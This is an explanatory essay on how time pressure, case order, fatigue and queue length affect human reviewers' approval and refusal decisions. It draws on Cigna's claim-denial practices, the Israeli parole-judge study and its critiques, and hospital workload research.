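Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, was one of the few who persisted. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a patient would need a test to document one. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

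### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) responded that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that patients have already been treated when it reviews the bill. In-network providers shouldn't charge patients for refused claims. In a separate statement, Cigna said that 94% of claims that go through PxDx are paid automatically, and that doctors can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company also said that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

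Most of this is compatible with ProPublica's report. If 6% of claims failed to match and doctors refused 300,000 of them in two months, PxDx would have handled about five million claims and paid 4.7 million. Those payments were probably quicker than under manual review, but the speed of those payments doesn't show whether doctors properly reviewed the claims that failed to match.

The two sides disagree about what the doctors did with those claims. Knowing how often a doctor overruled the software and paid would help. If doctors almost never did, the list determined the outcome, and an extra minute would have changed nothing unless they also opened the patient's file.

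No one outside Cigna knows how many of the refusals were wrong. Muney said that the system only identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and many of the mismatched claims may have been for tests that patients didn't need. Others may have had a wrong code, or an unusual but sound reason for the test. To find out, doctors would have to read the full medical records behind a few hundred randomly chosen refusals.

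### Four minutes for a treatment request

Cigna's prior authorizations are more informative about time pressure, because its doctors did look at individual cases. Prior authorization is the approval that insurers often require a patient's doctor to get before an expensive treatment. A 2024 ProPublica investigation, republished by the physicians' group PNHP, describes dashboards from early 2022 that gave a "handle time" for each kind of decision. The handle time was four minutes for a prior authorization, four and a half for a hospital discharge decision and two to five for most drug requests. Debby Day, then a medical director at Cigna, recalled colleagues telling her that they couldn't do a good job in four minutes.

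Day researched guidelines and studies before she refused a treatment, and she fell behind many of her colleagues. Often a nurse had already recommended a refusal and written the explanation. In a passage that beSpacific quotes, Day said that doctors could paste in the nurse's text and move on, which people at Cigna called "click and close". She said that repeated denials were "how you hit your numbers."

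Immigration officers described the reverse situation, in which they had to justify a refusal in detail but could approve with little effort. At Cigna, someone else had already prepared the refusal, and a doctor who disagreed with the nurse had to find the evidence that the treatment was necessary. In the terms of the search model, refusal was the default, and less time to search meant more false refusals.

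Day's account fits the model well, and another former medical director confirmed that "click and close" was common. But these are former employees' recollections, and a quick refusal can still be correct. If a hurried doctor accepts whatever the nurse proposes, the number of false refusals also depends on how good the nurses' recommendations are. Cigna could test whether time pressure affects decisions by giving doctors eight minutes instead of four on randomly chosen cases and comparing approval rates.

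Software can also be set up so that only a person can refuse a request. ProPublica reports that EviCore, which reviews treatment requests for insurers, uses an algorithm that can approve requests but not turn them down, and doubtful requests go to nurses and doctors. Reserving refusals for people clearly didn't make them rare, as EviCore had turned down almost 20% of requests in Arkansas, in full or in part, since 2021. The comparable figure for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's traditional Medicare, was about 7% in 2022, though the requests may have been quite different.

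### The case against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that Cigna hadn't used its PxDx software on the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. The judge let other plaintiffs continue to argue that Cigna had breached its duties to members and broken California law. The state allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional with the relevant competence, to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. The judge reasoned that if doctors spent 1.2 seconds per claim, they couldn't even be overseeing the software.

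The ruling doesn't confirm the 1.2-second figure, because a judge at that stage has to assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Cigna called the figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It also pointed out that the judge had dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the unpaid benefits themselves.

No trial has tested either side's account. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The court had earlier set a trial for November 2027. Lawyers in a similar case in Connecticut are sharing the witness interviews. If the documents become public, they could show how long doctors took and how often they disagreed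 with the software.

NFP, an insurance broker, reports that several state legislatures were considering rules on the use of AI in coverage decisions. Such rules might not cover PxDx, which Cigna describes as simple code-matching software that doesn't use AI. California's existing law avoids this problem because it regulates who makes the decision, whatever technology the insurer uses.

### Who appeals, and who wins?

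Official figures on appeals cover far more decisions than the Cigna records. Medicare Advantage insurers must report how many prior authorization requests they refuse and what happens on appeal. The health policy organisation KFF analysed these reports, along with figures for traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for only a few services. The table uses 2022 figures for traditional Medicare because its later appeal figures aren't comparable.

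| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | 260,986 |
| Refused, in full or in part | 7.7% | 27.6% |
| Refusals appealed | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 80.7% | 28.7% |
| Refusals overturned, as a share of all refusals | 9.3% | 1.8% |

According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), private insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 of these refusals and won at least partly in about 380,000 cases, or about 9% of all refusals. Nobody knows how many of the 3.6 million unchallenged refusals were also wrong.

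The trend in appeals suggests that the true share of wrong refusals is well above 9%. People appealed 7.5% of refusals in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024. If only the strongest cases had been reaching appeal, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have dropped noticeably, but it stayed above 80% throughout. Many people who didn't appeal would therefore probably have won too, although the kinds of treatment insurers refused may also have changed.

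KFF notes that some appeals may have succeeded because the doctor later supplied documents missing from the original request. A reviewer with four minutes and an incomplete file might have been right to refuse the request. With more time, she could perhaps have called the doctor for the missing documents and avoided an appeal.

Insurers differ widely in how often they lose appeals. Centene, which refused 12.3% of requests, lost 95.5% of appeals, while Kaiser lost 51%. Centene's reviewers may have been careless, or the company may have readily reversed refusals once doctors sent more evidence. KFF couldn't compare similar treatments because insurers report only totals for each contract with the government. In 2026, the agency that runs Medicare began a pilot to collect figures for each plan and type of service. If researchers also had review times for the same decisions, they could test whether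 the insurers that allow the least time per review lose the most appeals.

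## Do decisions get worse as the day goes on?

Reviewers probably don't get much worse just because they have already made a lot of decisions. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Israeli parole boards, where judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. But the order of cases and the timing of breaks may explain much of that fall. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) found no similar pattern among Swedish nurses (*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*).

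This question is hard to answer partly because researchers define decision fatigue in different ways. In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) describe it as a gradual shift toward decisions that take less mental effort. A reviewer could shift this way without making more mistakes if the easier option is usually right.

### From 65% to nearly zero

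*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on 50 days. Most of the prisoners wanted parole, and the rest wanted a change in their conditions, such as the removal of a tracking device. Each judge sat with a criminologist and a social worker, heard about 23 contested cases a day and spent an average of six minutes on each. The judges refused 64% of the requests.

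A late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions. Within each session, the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero, and after each meal it returned to about 65%. All eight judges were more likely to grant a request at the start of a session than at the end. The gap also appeared among prisoners with similar records. For men with a rehabilitation plan and no earlier imprisonment, judges granted 52% to 63% of requests (depending on time served) heard among the first three in a session, but 9% to 27% of those heard among the last three.

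The researchers suggested that making repeated decisions tires judges, and that tired judges fall back on the default outcome, which is to leave the prisoner where he is. Refusing did take less work. Unfavourable rulings took 5.2 minutes on average and favourable ones 7.4, and the written verdicts averaged 47 and 90 words respectively. When the researchers included both the number of earlier decisions and the minutes that had passed in their analysis, only the number of decisions mattered. Deciding, rather than sitting in court, may therefore have tired the judges, but the two measures rose together so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

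Danziger and colleagues didn't measure tiredness, and they acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether food, rest or a better mood had made the difference after a break. Of the decisions they counted as refusals, 48% were postponements, which the board usually reviewed again about a month later. A judge who postpones a case just before lunch may be short of time rather than too tired to think about it.

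### Who came last?

The study depends on the order of cases being arbitrary. According to Danziger and colleagues, the order depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers waited in a room where they couldn't follow the proceedings, and the judges decided when to eat without knowing the details of the next case.

For *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed three lawyers, a parole judge and five officials, who gave a different account. They said the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In the paper's own data, which included 227 decisions from 12 more hearing days, about a third of prisoners had no lawyer. These prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one.

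Hearing prisoners with lawyers first would make the success rate fall during every session and recover after every break, even if the judges never tired. But it can't explain the whole fall. If every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and nobody at the end did, the rate would drop by 20 percentage points, from 35% to 15%, which is about a third of the drop in the original study.

The original researchers replied that the decline remained after they controlled for whether a prisoner had a lawyer. Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they didn't report whether the decline was as steep as before. Statistical controls also adjust only for what was measured, and controlling for whether a lawyer was present doesn't control for how good the lawyer was.

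### A judge who never tires

Glöckner showed that sensible planning could produce a similar curve. He simulated a judge who makes no mistakes and doesn't get tired. Her 10,000 cases arrive in random order. Of these, 36% deserve a favourable ruling, and those cases take longer, as they did in Israel. She works in sessions of about an hour. If the next case would run past the end of the session, she takes her break first and hears that case afterwards.

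Suppose she has five minutes left. About 46% of the cases she would refuse are short enough to finish in that time, but only 12% of the cases she would grant are. Among the cases she can still start, the share of grants is

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

So her approval rate falls from 36% to about 13% just before the break, although she has decided every case correctly. The next session then opens with the long case she put off, and because long cases are more often grants, the rate jumps after the break. A session also reaches a twelfth or thirteenth case only if most of its cases were quick, so the right-hand end of the graph comes mainly from sessions with many refusals.

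This explanation's weak point is that the judge has to guess roughly how long a case will take before she opens it. She might go by the amount of paper or by which lawyer is waiting, but Danziger and colleagues maintain that judges got the details only when the prisoner appeared. When Glöckner removed this foresight from his simulation, the decline disappeared. A decline of about 15 percentage points returned when he also made neighbouring rulings slightly alike and dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph. The last case before a break is more likely to be long, so dropping it removes more grants than refusals.

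Even with foresight, the simulated rate started at about 45%, well short of 65%. The simulation also does not easily explain the first case of the morning, because a judge is unlikely to carry a long case over to another day. Glöckner concluded that planning could account for a fall of 15 to 45 points, and that the ordering of prisoners with and without lawyers might explain some of the rest.

### Is the effect too large to be fatigue?

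The original explanation drew on the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control and hard thinking use up a limited mental resource. Psychologists had reported many experiments in which people did worse on a second demanding task after a first one. But when 23 laboratories repeated such an experiment with 2,142 participants, they found an effect of only 0.04 standard deviations, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. An earlier analysis that corrected for unpublished null results had put the average effect between −0.10 and 0.25.

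Glöckner calculates that a drop in the approval rate from 65% to 5% corresponds to an effect of 1.96 standard deviations. By the same conversion, an effect of 0.25 would lower a 65% rate to about 54%, and an effect of 0.04 would lower it to about 63%.

The judges took their first break after an average of 7.8 contested cases. At six minutes each, that is about 47 minutes of deliberation. This seems too short for a judge to go from granting most requests to granting none, even if a day in court is more draining than an experiment.

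The graph also exaggerates what happened on a typical day. Danziger and colleagues report in their supplement that the fall is about 45 points, rather than 65, when the graph covers the first 80% of cases in each session instead of the first 95%. They also showed 16 members of the parole boards three descriptions of how rulings might change during a session. Nobody chose the real pattern, and 15 thought that the order of cases made no difference. The researchers took this as a sign that people don't notice the effect. It could equally mean that the effect was smaller than it looks on the graph.

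The failed replications remove the main theoretical reason to expect such a decline, but they don't show that no decline occurred. Fatigue could also work by making it more effortful to pay attention, which is how Andersson and colleagues treat it. A tired reviewer can still think hard but is less willing to, so she gathers less information and relies more on what she already expects.

Economists have a model for this, called rational inattention. Take a reviewer who minds both kinds of mistake equally, and let g be the share of items that deserve approval. If k is the cost of attention compared with the harm of a wrong decision, and a = e^(1/k), then

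approval rate = [g(1 + a) − 1] / (a − 1)

share of decisions that are wrong = 1 / (1 + a)

These formulas apply until the approval rate reaches zero. From then on, a reviewer with mostly undeserving items refuses everything unread. With g at 36%, the overall share of favourable rulings in Israel, they give:

| Cost of attention (k) | Approval rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 35% | 2% |
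| 0.5 | 32% | 12% |
| 1 | 20% | 27% |
| 2 | 0% | 36% |

In this model, the approval rate falls to zero only if the cost of attention rises eightfold from the top row to the bottom one, which is a lot for a session of about an hour. When that cost first rises, errors also increase much faster than approvals fall. The reviewer makes six times as many wrong decisions in the second row as in the first, but her approval rate is only three percentage points lower.

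The model can't account for the initial approval rate of 65%. A fully attentive reviewer would approve only the 36% of requests that deserve it. If 65% of prisoners actually deserved a favourable ruling, a judge who had stopped paying attention would do better to grant every request, unless she was much more worried about releasing the wrong person than about wrongly keeping someone in prison.

### New data from the same parole boards

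Two of the original researchers later studied the same setting again with new data. In the discussion paper *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 parole rulings from 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008. The chance of parole again fell with the number of cases since the last break, but only from about 60% to around 30%.

The researchers think the fall may be smaller because they kept all the cases in each session this time. Leaving out 779 cases that the board had postponed for administrative reasons may also matter, since the 2011 study had counted postponements as refusals.

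Meier and colleagues also responded to both critiques. The decline remained when they controlled for whether a prisoner had a lawyer and when they analyzed prisoners with and without lawyers separately. Eleven other recorded characteristics didn't vary with a case's position in the session. They also tested several predictions of the planning explanation and found little sign that judges were aiming for a particular session length. This makes it less likely that scheduling explains the whole decline.

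It is still unclear how the boards ordered their cases. The 2011 study attributed the order mainly to lawyers' arrival times, while the critics' interviewees said prisoners arrived in groups by prison, with those without lawyers last. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service had set the order at random, although late vans and lawyers sometimes changed it. The researchers can't share the new data because of a confidentiality agreement with the courts, so outsiders can't easily check which account fits best.

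The size of the paper's main result is another reason for caution. Meier and colleagues assumed that a prisoner's place in the session is arbitrary and used it to estimate parole's effect on reoffending. They estimate that raising the chance of parole by one percentage point lowers the chance of returning to prison by 0.6 points. If so, paroling 100 extra prisoners because they appeared early would keep 60 of them from going back. In the raw data, 36.7% of prisoners with early release returned to prison, compared with 49.9% of those without it, a gap of only 13 points.

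Parole might help these prisoners unusually well. But the estimate would be too large if the prisoners who appeared late were more likely to reoffend for reasons missing from the files, in which case judges might have had good grounds for refusing more of them.

Other courts don't show a consistent pattern. Meier and colleagues cite work by Plonsky and others on asylum judges, who decided up to five cases a day and were less likely to grant asylum to earlier applicants. The parole hearings showed the opposite pattern, though five cases a day may be too few to tire a judge.

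### Prescribing later in the day

Family doctors also seem to choose the easier option more often as they work through their patients. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* describes two such findings. Linder and colleagues found that primary care physicians became more likely to prescribe antibiotics as their shift went on, and Philpot and colleagues found more opioid prescriptions for low-back pain by the end of the day. Writing either prescription is usually quicker than refusing it.

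These patterns are consistent with fatigue, but they have other possible causes. Patients who book late appointments may have different complaints from those who come in early. Doctors may also be running behind by the afternoon and prescribe to save time, which would be an effect of time pressure rather than fatigue. The physicians who admitted more emergency patients near the end of their shifts may have been thinking about going home. Andersson and colleagues decided not to use time of day as a measure of fatigue because they considered the risk from changes in the mix of patients too great.

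They also object that researchers can call almost any trend decision fatigue after seeing it. In the studies they list, tired doctors prescribe more drugs, tired surgeons recommend fewer operations, and tired nurses rate callers' problems as more urgent. Each of these can count as the easy or safe choice. But if surgeons had recommended more operations in the afternoon, researchers could have argued that agreeing to operate was easier than explaining why not. Few researchers had committed to a direction before looking at the data, so the number of positive findings is weaker evidence than it seems.

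*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including 13 from healthcare, five from finance and only two from courts. One of the finance articles examined 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that analysts were less accurate, and relied more on shortcuts, after issuing several forecasts in a day. This is better evidence of declining quality than a change in prescribing, because anyone can compare a forecast with what the company went on to earn. But analysts may choose which company to deal with first, and if they start with the ones they know best, the later forecasts would be less accurate even without fatigue.

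### Nurses at the same hour of the day

Andersson and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in their study of nurses who answer calls to Sweden's medical advice line. After each call, the nurse uses a five-level scale to rate how urgently the caller needs care. Nurses can't choose their calls, and which nurse gets which caller at any given moment is essentially random.

The researchers first explored 203,100 ratings by 200 nurses to find fair comparisons, and settled on two. The first compared nurses who had been working since the morning with nurses who had just started the afternoon shift. Their shifts overlapped around the middle of the day, so both groups took the same mix of calls at the same hour. The second compared calls before and after a break, during periods when calls came in quick succession.

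They then wrote down two predictions, and a journal accepted the plan before they ran the main analysis. The first was that tired nurses would more often give whichever rating they personally used most. The second was that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent on average, since that is a safe answer when a nurse hasn't ruled out something serious.

The data supported neither prediction. In all the main tests, they were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had an effect in the predicted direction, and the researchers had set 10 times as the threshold for conclusive evidence. This study is the strongest single piece of evidence here because it separates hours worked from time of day and left the researchers little room to choose a favorable analysis.

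The nurses' average ratings don't show whether they were equally accurate throughout, because a tired nurse could rate one caller too high and another too low without changing her average. Andersson and colleagues also accept that a weaker effect, or one limited to certain kinds of work, could still exist.

### Reading mammograms in a different order

Breast screening is a good place to look for errors of attention, because readers go through large batches of images and very few contain a cancer. Psychologists have long reported that people watching for rare targets become less likely to notice them over time, an effect called the vigilance decrement.

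*Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) examined four years of records from an English screening centre, where seven readers had reported more than 170,000 cases. The readers called back 2.3% more women for further tests in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. This is probably a relative difference, since the readers called back only 3.6% to 5.9% of women overall. If so, a rate of 5% just after a break would fall to about 4.9%, or about one fewer woman called back in every 900. We can't tell from this whether the readers were missing cancers or just raising fewer false alarms.

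At that time, the two readers who checked each mammogram in England normally went through a batch in the same order. If readers do lose concentration, both would lose it on the same women's mammograms. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues therefore designed a randomised trial of changing the order, described in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (2014). Randomising deals with the main weakness of the parole study, because differences between the groups can't come from which cases happened to be last.

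But the trial is a much better test of the remedy than of fatigue itself. Suppose a reader misses 10% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 20% in the second half, and the two readers' mistakes are independent. If both use the same order, they both miss 1% of the cancers in the first half and 4% in the second, or 2.5% on average. If one of them starts from the other end, every cancer has one fresh reader and one tired one, and they both miss 2%. In general, if the two miss rates are p₁ and p₂, changing the order saves

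(p₂ − p₁)² / 2

of all cancers. Here that is half a percentage point, even though each reader's miss rate doubles within the batch. Among 100,000 women with 400 cancers, the different order would find two more. So if a trial like this finds about the same number of cancers in both groups, readers may still be tiring a good deal, and all one can safely conclude is that changing the order isn't worth much. A clear difference would be harder to explain without a loss of vigilance.

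### Fatigue, the easier option or scheduling?

Scheduling probably explains much of the original parole result, so the fall from 65% to nearly zero is not a reliable estimate of the effect of tiredness. Scheduling may not explain the whole result, since a smaller decline remained in the newer data after the researchers tested for both lawyers and planning. Until someone outside the original team can examine how those cases reached the judges, we can't tell whether the remaining decline is a real effect of case order or reflects another difference between prisoners heard early and those heard late.

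The claim that reviewers drift toward the easier option has more support. Similar patterns appear among doctors, and Meier and colleagues cite a study in which voters chose the status quo more often further down a long ballot. The claim that fatigue causes this drift is the weakest of the three, because the laboratory effect behind it has mostly failed to replicate and the test that best isolated fatigue on the job found no effect.

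Working long hours can still make people's decisions worse. The radiologists whose errors peaked after ten hours on shift had been working far longer than a judge who had been deliberating for 47 minutes. But a manager whose reviewers refuse more claims in the afternoon should check which claims arrive then before blaming fatigue. The simplest way is to shuffle the queue for a few weeks and see whether the pattern persists.

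## Do reviewers speed up when the queue grows, and what does it cost?

People often work faster when more work is waiting, but they can't always keep it up, and they save some of the time by doing the work less well. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where staff treat or move patients, so it is less clear how far it applies to people who approve or refuse items.

Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues (2018), in *Load Effect on Service Times*, point out that most textbook models of queues assume a worker's average time per case does not depend on how many cases are waiting. Even so, these models show why a reviewer with a long queue would want to hurry.

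### Waiting times near full capacity

Utilisation is the rate at which items arrive (λ) divided by the rate at which reviewers can decide them (μ):

ρ = λ / μ

If nine items arrive each hour and a reviewer can decide 12, her utilisation is 75%. Items still have to wait, because several may arrive together, and she can't use the idle minutes she had earlier. In the simplest textbook model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary widely, the average wait before a review starts is

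wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average length of a review. The table shows the wait when reviews average five minutes, and how it changes if the reviewer takes 10% less time over each item while arrivals stay the same.

| Utilisation with five-minute reviews | Average wait | Average wait if reviews are 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes | 12 minutes |
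| 90% | 45 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 95% | 95 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes | 37 minutes |

Waits climb steeply near 100% utilisation because the reviewer has little spare time to clear a backlog. At 99%, she has about five spare minutes in an eight-hour day. Cutting each review from five minutes to four and a half then shortens the average wait by more than seven hours. On the usual speed-accuracy curve, it would reduce her accuracy only slightly if five minutes per review was ample. At 50% utilisation, the same cut shortens the average wait by about one minute.

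### Faster work in a busy hospital

Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, tested whether workload affects how fast people work in two parts of an American teaching hospital. They first studied 17,000 trips by transporters, the staff who move patients around the building. When the share of transporters who were busy rose by 20%, trips became about 3% shorter, which is enough to absorb only a fraction of the extra work.

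Transporters also slowed down after a long busy spell. When their load had been ten percentage points above usual for four hours, trips took about 0.9% longer. The hospital didn't record mistakes such as taking a patient to the wrong place, so the researchers couldn't tell whether faster trips had more of them.

The researchers then examined 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients. A 10% rise in the number of occupied beds went with stays that were about 20%, or more than two days, shorter. But overwork, which the researchers define as the amount by which the unit's load exceeded its usual level over the previous week, lengthened stays by about 2% per percentage point. At those rates, nine points of overwork would cancel the reduction. When the researchers left overwork out, a 10% rise in load shortened stays by only about 6%. That smaller figure may be closer to what a hospital would notice,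 because high load and overwork tend to occur together.

Overwork was also associated with more deaths. According to the paper's abstract, a 10% increase in overwork raised the likelihood of death by 2%, meaning 2 percentage points. About 6.8% of patients died in hospital, so the increase would take the death rate to about 9%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 7% to a 90% increase in the odds of death.

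Kc and Terwiesch found no clear link between deaths in hospital and the workload at the time. But busy units sent patients home earlier, and each day of early discharge raised the odds of death in the next 30 days by about 14%. Fewer than 1% of patients died in that period, and each day of early discharge added less than one death per 1,000 patients. The main danger in this unit seems to have come from sustained overload rather than a single busy day.

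### Thresholds near 93% occupancy

Load could also become dangerous only beyond a certain point. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2015), in *Stress on the Ward*, argue that hospitals cope with rising occupancy until they run out of ways to absorb it. Managers can call in extra staff, pay for overtime or cancel planned operations, and doctors and nurses can work harder. Once hospitals have used up these options, staff start to cut corners and make more mistakes.

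The researchers tested this on 82,280 seriously ill patients in 83 German hospitals. Occupancy had no detectable effect on deaths in the first week until it passed 92.5%, above which deaths rose sharply. High occupancy accounted for 78 of the 4,247 deaths in the sample, or 1.8%. But only 17% of patients were exposed to occupancy above the threshold, and it accounted for about one in seven deaths among them.

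This may explain why Kc and Terwiesch found no link between load and deaths. The average load in their unit was 78%, and if loads followed a bell curve, only about one patient in 20 would have had an average above 92.5%. Testing for a steady increase in deaths across all levels of load can easily miss a sudden increase at the highest loads.

The exact threshold is less reliable than the general pattern. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 88.9% to 96%, and Kuntz and colleagues lacked dependable counts of usable beds, so they measured each department's occupancy against its own fullest night. Busy hospitals may also send healthier patients home, which would raise the death rate among those who remain even if care were just as good, but two different corrections for this gave almost the same threshold. A later University of Basel study, which Niggli describes in *Excessive bed occupancy in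 hospitals leads to rising mortality*, found that smaller hospitals reach their limit at much lower occupancy, so no single percentage is safe for every hospital.

Speeding up also seems to have a limit. Berry Jaeker and Tucker (2017), in *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, studied 203 hospitals in California and found that as occupancy rose, patients' stays at first grew longer, then became shorter as staff discharged patients early, then lengthened again above 93% occupancy. Delasay and colleagues suggest that hospitals had by then run out of patients they could send home early. Berry Jaeker and Tucker estimate that using flexible staff at busy times instead could have saved these hospitals up to $138 million over 23 months.

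### Where the saved time comes from

Delasay and colleagues divide the time a case takes into

T = W / S + D

where W is the amount of work it needs, S is the speed of work and D is any time when nobody is working on it. Busy people can reduce T in several ways, and only some of them make the result worse.

Cutting the time that finished work spends waiting is usually harmless. Long and Mathews found that patients left intensive care sooner when it was full because they spent less time waiting for a transfer, while the time they received care stayed the same. A reviewer might likewise sign a finished decision right away instead of leaving it until the afternoon. Ibanez and colleagues found that radiologists took twice as long to read a case straight after a break as at other times, so a reviewer with fewer gaps between items could also finish more of them without reviewing most of them less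 carefully.

Working faster can be harmless, as when toll collectors with a line of cars chat less with drivers. But reviewers who read a file faster may skip sentences.

Cutting W means leaving out steps or stopping early. How much harm this does depends on whether the missing work could have changed the result. Batt and Terwiesch found that emergency departments ran fewer tests on less urgent patients when the waiting room was fuller. Many of the skipped tests might have found nothing. But of the 12 studies of such cuts that Delasay and colleagues list, four found none. In one of the four, doctors with more patients asked just as many relevant questions and performed just as many examinations.

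A worker can also save her own time by passing work to someone else, as emergency physicians may do when they admit a patient near the end of a shift. The organisation may gain nothing, because another person has to finish the job. An employer who sees only that the average review has become shorter can't tell how reviewers saved the time.

### Missing details in discharge notes

Busy doctors may protect the work that patients see and cut back on paperwork. Powell, Savin and Savva (2012), in *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*, looked for this in the trauma department of a large American hospital. When a patient leaves, the physician writes a discharge note, which professional coders use to classify the case. A "high-severity" classification earns the hospital 47.8% more on average.

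Among 6,165 patients, 47% received the high-severity code. Each additional patient the physician discharged on the same day lowered the chance of receiving it by about two percentage points. After adjustment for the patients' conditions and other characteristics, physicians who discharged three or more patients in a day were about five points less likely to obtain the code for each patient than those who discharged one. The researchers estimated the loss at 1.1% of the department's revenue (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 1.9%).

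Low severity is in effect the default, because a patient gets the higher code only if the note records complications or other illnesses. A physician who forgets to mention one can only lower the classification. This matches the search model with refusal as the default. The effect was also about twice as large for conditions the department saw once a month as for those it saw four times a month, perhaps because physicians knew from habit what to write about the common ones.

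The share of high-severity cases did not rise in the days after a busy one, as it should have if busy physicians had discharged milder cases and kept the serious ones for later. Powell and colleagues concluded that the notes had become less complete. But nobody reread the patients' records to see what the notes had left out, so the number of wrong codes is an inference.

### When stopping early makes sense

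A reviewer who spends less time on each item as the queue grows may be making a sensible choice. *Operations Systems with Discretionary Task Completion* (Hopp, Iravani and Yuen, 2007) models work in which people decide for themselves when a task is finished. Yuen gives physicians, engineers and financial analysts as examples, in contrast to bank tellers and checkout clerks. In the model, workers should continue with an item only while another minute improves the result enough to justify the delay. Each extra minute holds up more items when the queue is long, so they should stop sooner. Delasay and colleagues explain that this holds when extra time always improves the result, but by less and less.

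A simplified example shows how the rule works. Suppose a reviewer needs one minute on average to find a fault, and each extra second delays everyone already in the queue by a second. If n items are waiting, her best review time and the share of faults she misses are

t = ln(K / n) minutes

share missed = n / K

K reflects how much her employer cares about mistakes compared with delay. If five minutes is the right amount of time to spend when one item is waiting, K is about 148.

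| Items waiting | Best review time | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 0.7% |
| 10 | 2 minutes 42 seconds | 6.7% |
| 20 | 2 minutes | 13.5% |
| 50 | 1 minute 5 seconds | 33.7% |

With 50 items waiting, she misses 50 times as many faults as with one, even though she follows the rule perfectly. The rule is therefore only as good as the employer's estimate of the harm from delay. It differs from haste because she cuts the least productive minutes first and returns to five-minute reviews when the queue clears. A reviewer who always spent 65 seconds on each item would miss a third of the faults even when nobody was waiting.

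Hopp and his co-authors also show that adding staff can make congestion worse, because workers with more help may spend longer on each task. If a manager hires another reviewer and the queue doesn't shrink, the reviewers may still be making better decisions.

Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013) studied the related choice of how many tests to run before deciding a case when others are waiting. Delasay and colleagues report that the study also found it can be best to do less for each case. The reasoning is the same as for Wald's inspector, except that it also counts the delay to people in line. Suppose a wrong decision does as much harm as making one applicant wait 100 minutes, and the reviewer can run one more check that takes two minutes and is right 80% of the time. With two others waiting, the check adds four minutes of delay in total, so it is worth running if she is less than 76% sure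 of her answer. With ten waiting, it is worth running only if she is less than 60% sure. With more than 15, she should decide at once, even if her answer would be no better than a coin toss.

A reviewer following a rule like this drops checks first on the items she is fairly sure about and last on the doubtful ones. She loses less accuracy for each minute saved than a hurried reviewer who cuts the same amount from every item. The emergency departments that ran fewer tests on less urgent patients may have been doing something similar, but nobody has shown that reviewers follow such a rule.

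In Savla and Frazzoli's model, an operator's speed depends on how busy she has recently been, and the system releases a new task only when her recent activity is below a threshold. If all tasks are the same size, a well-chosen threshold lets her handle the highest possible rate of arrivals. Short rests can therefore increase output if sustained load slows people as much as it did in the heart surgery unit.

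### From hospital wards to approvals and refusals

Kc and Terwiesch said their findings still had to be tested in airport baggage screening, port security and loan underwriting. The closest result that Delasay and colleagues cite is from Staats and Gino, who found that bank employees processed loans faster when they had more requests. This supports the idea that reviewers change pace, but we can't tell from it whether they made worse decisions.

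The thresholds near 93% shouldn't be used as targets for reviewers, because they measure how full a ward is rather than how much of a reviewer's time is taken up. Patients on a crowded ward can also die because a nurse arrives late, even if every decision about their care was right. The discharge notes are a better guide, because the physician had to find and record evidence, and the loss was easy to overlook.

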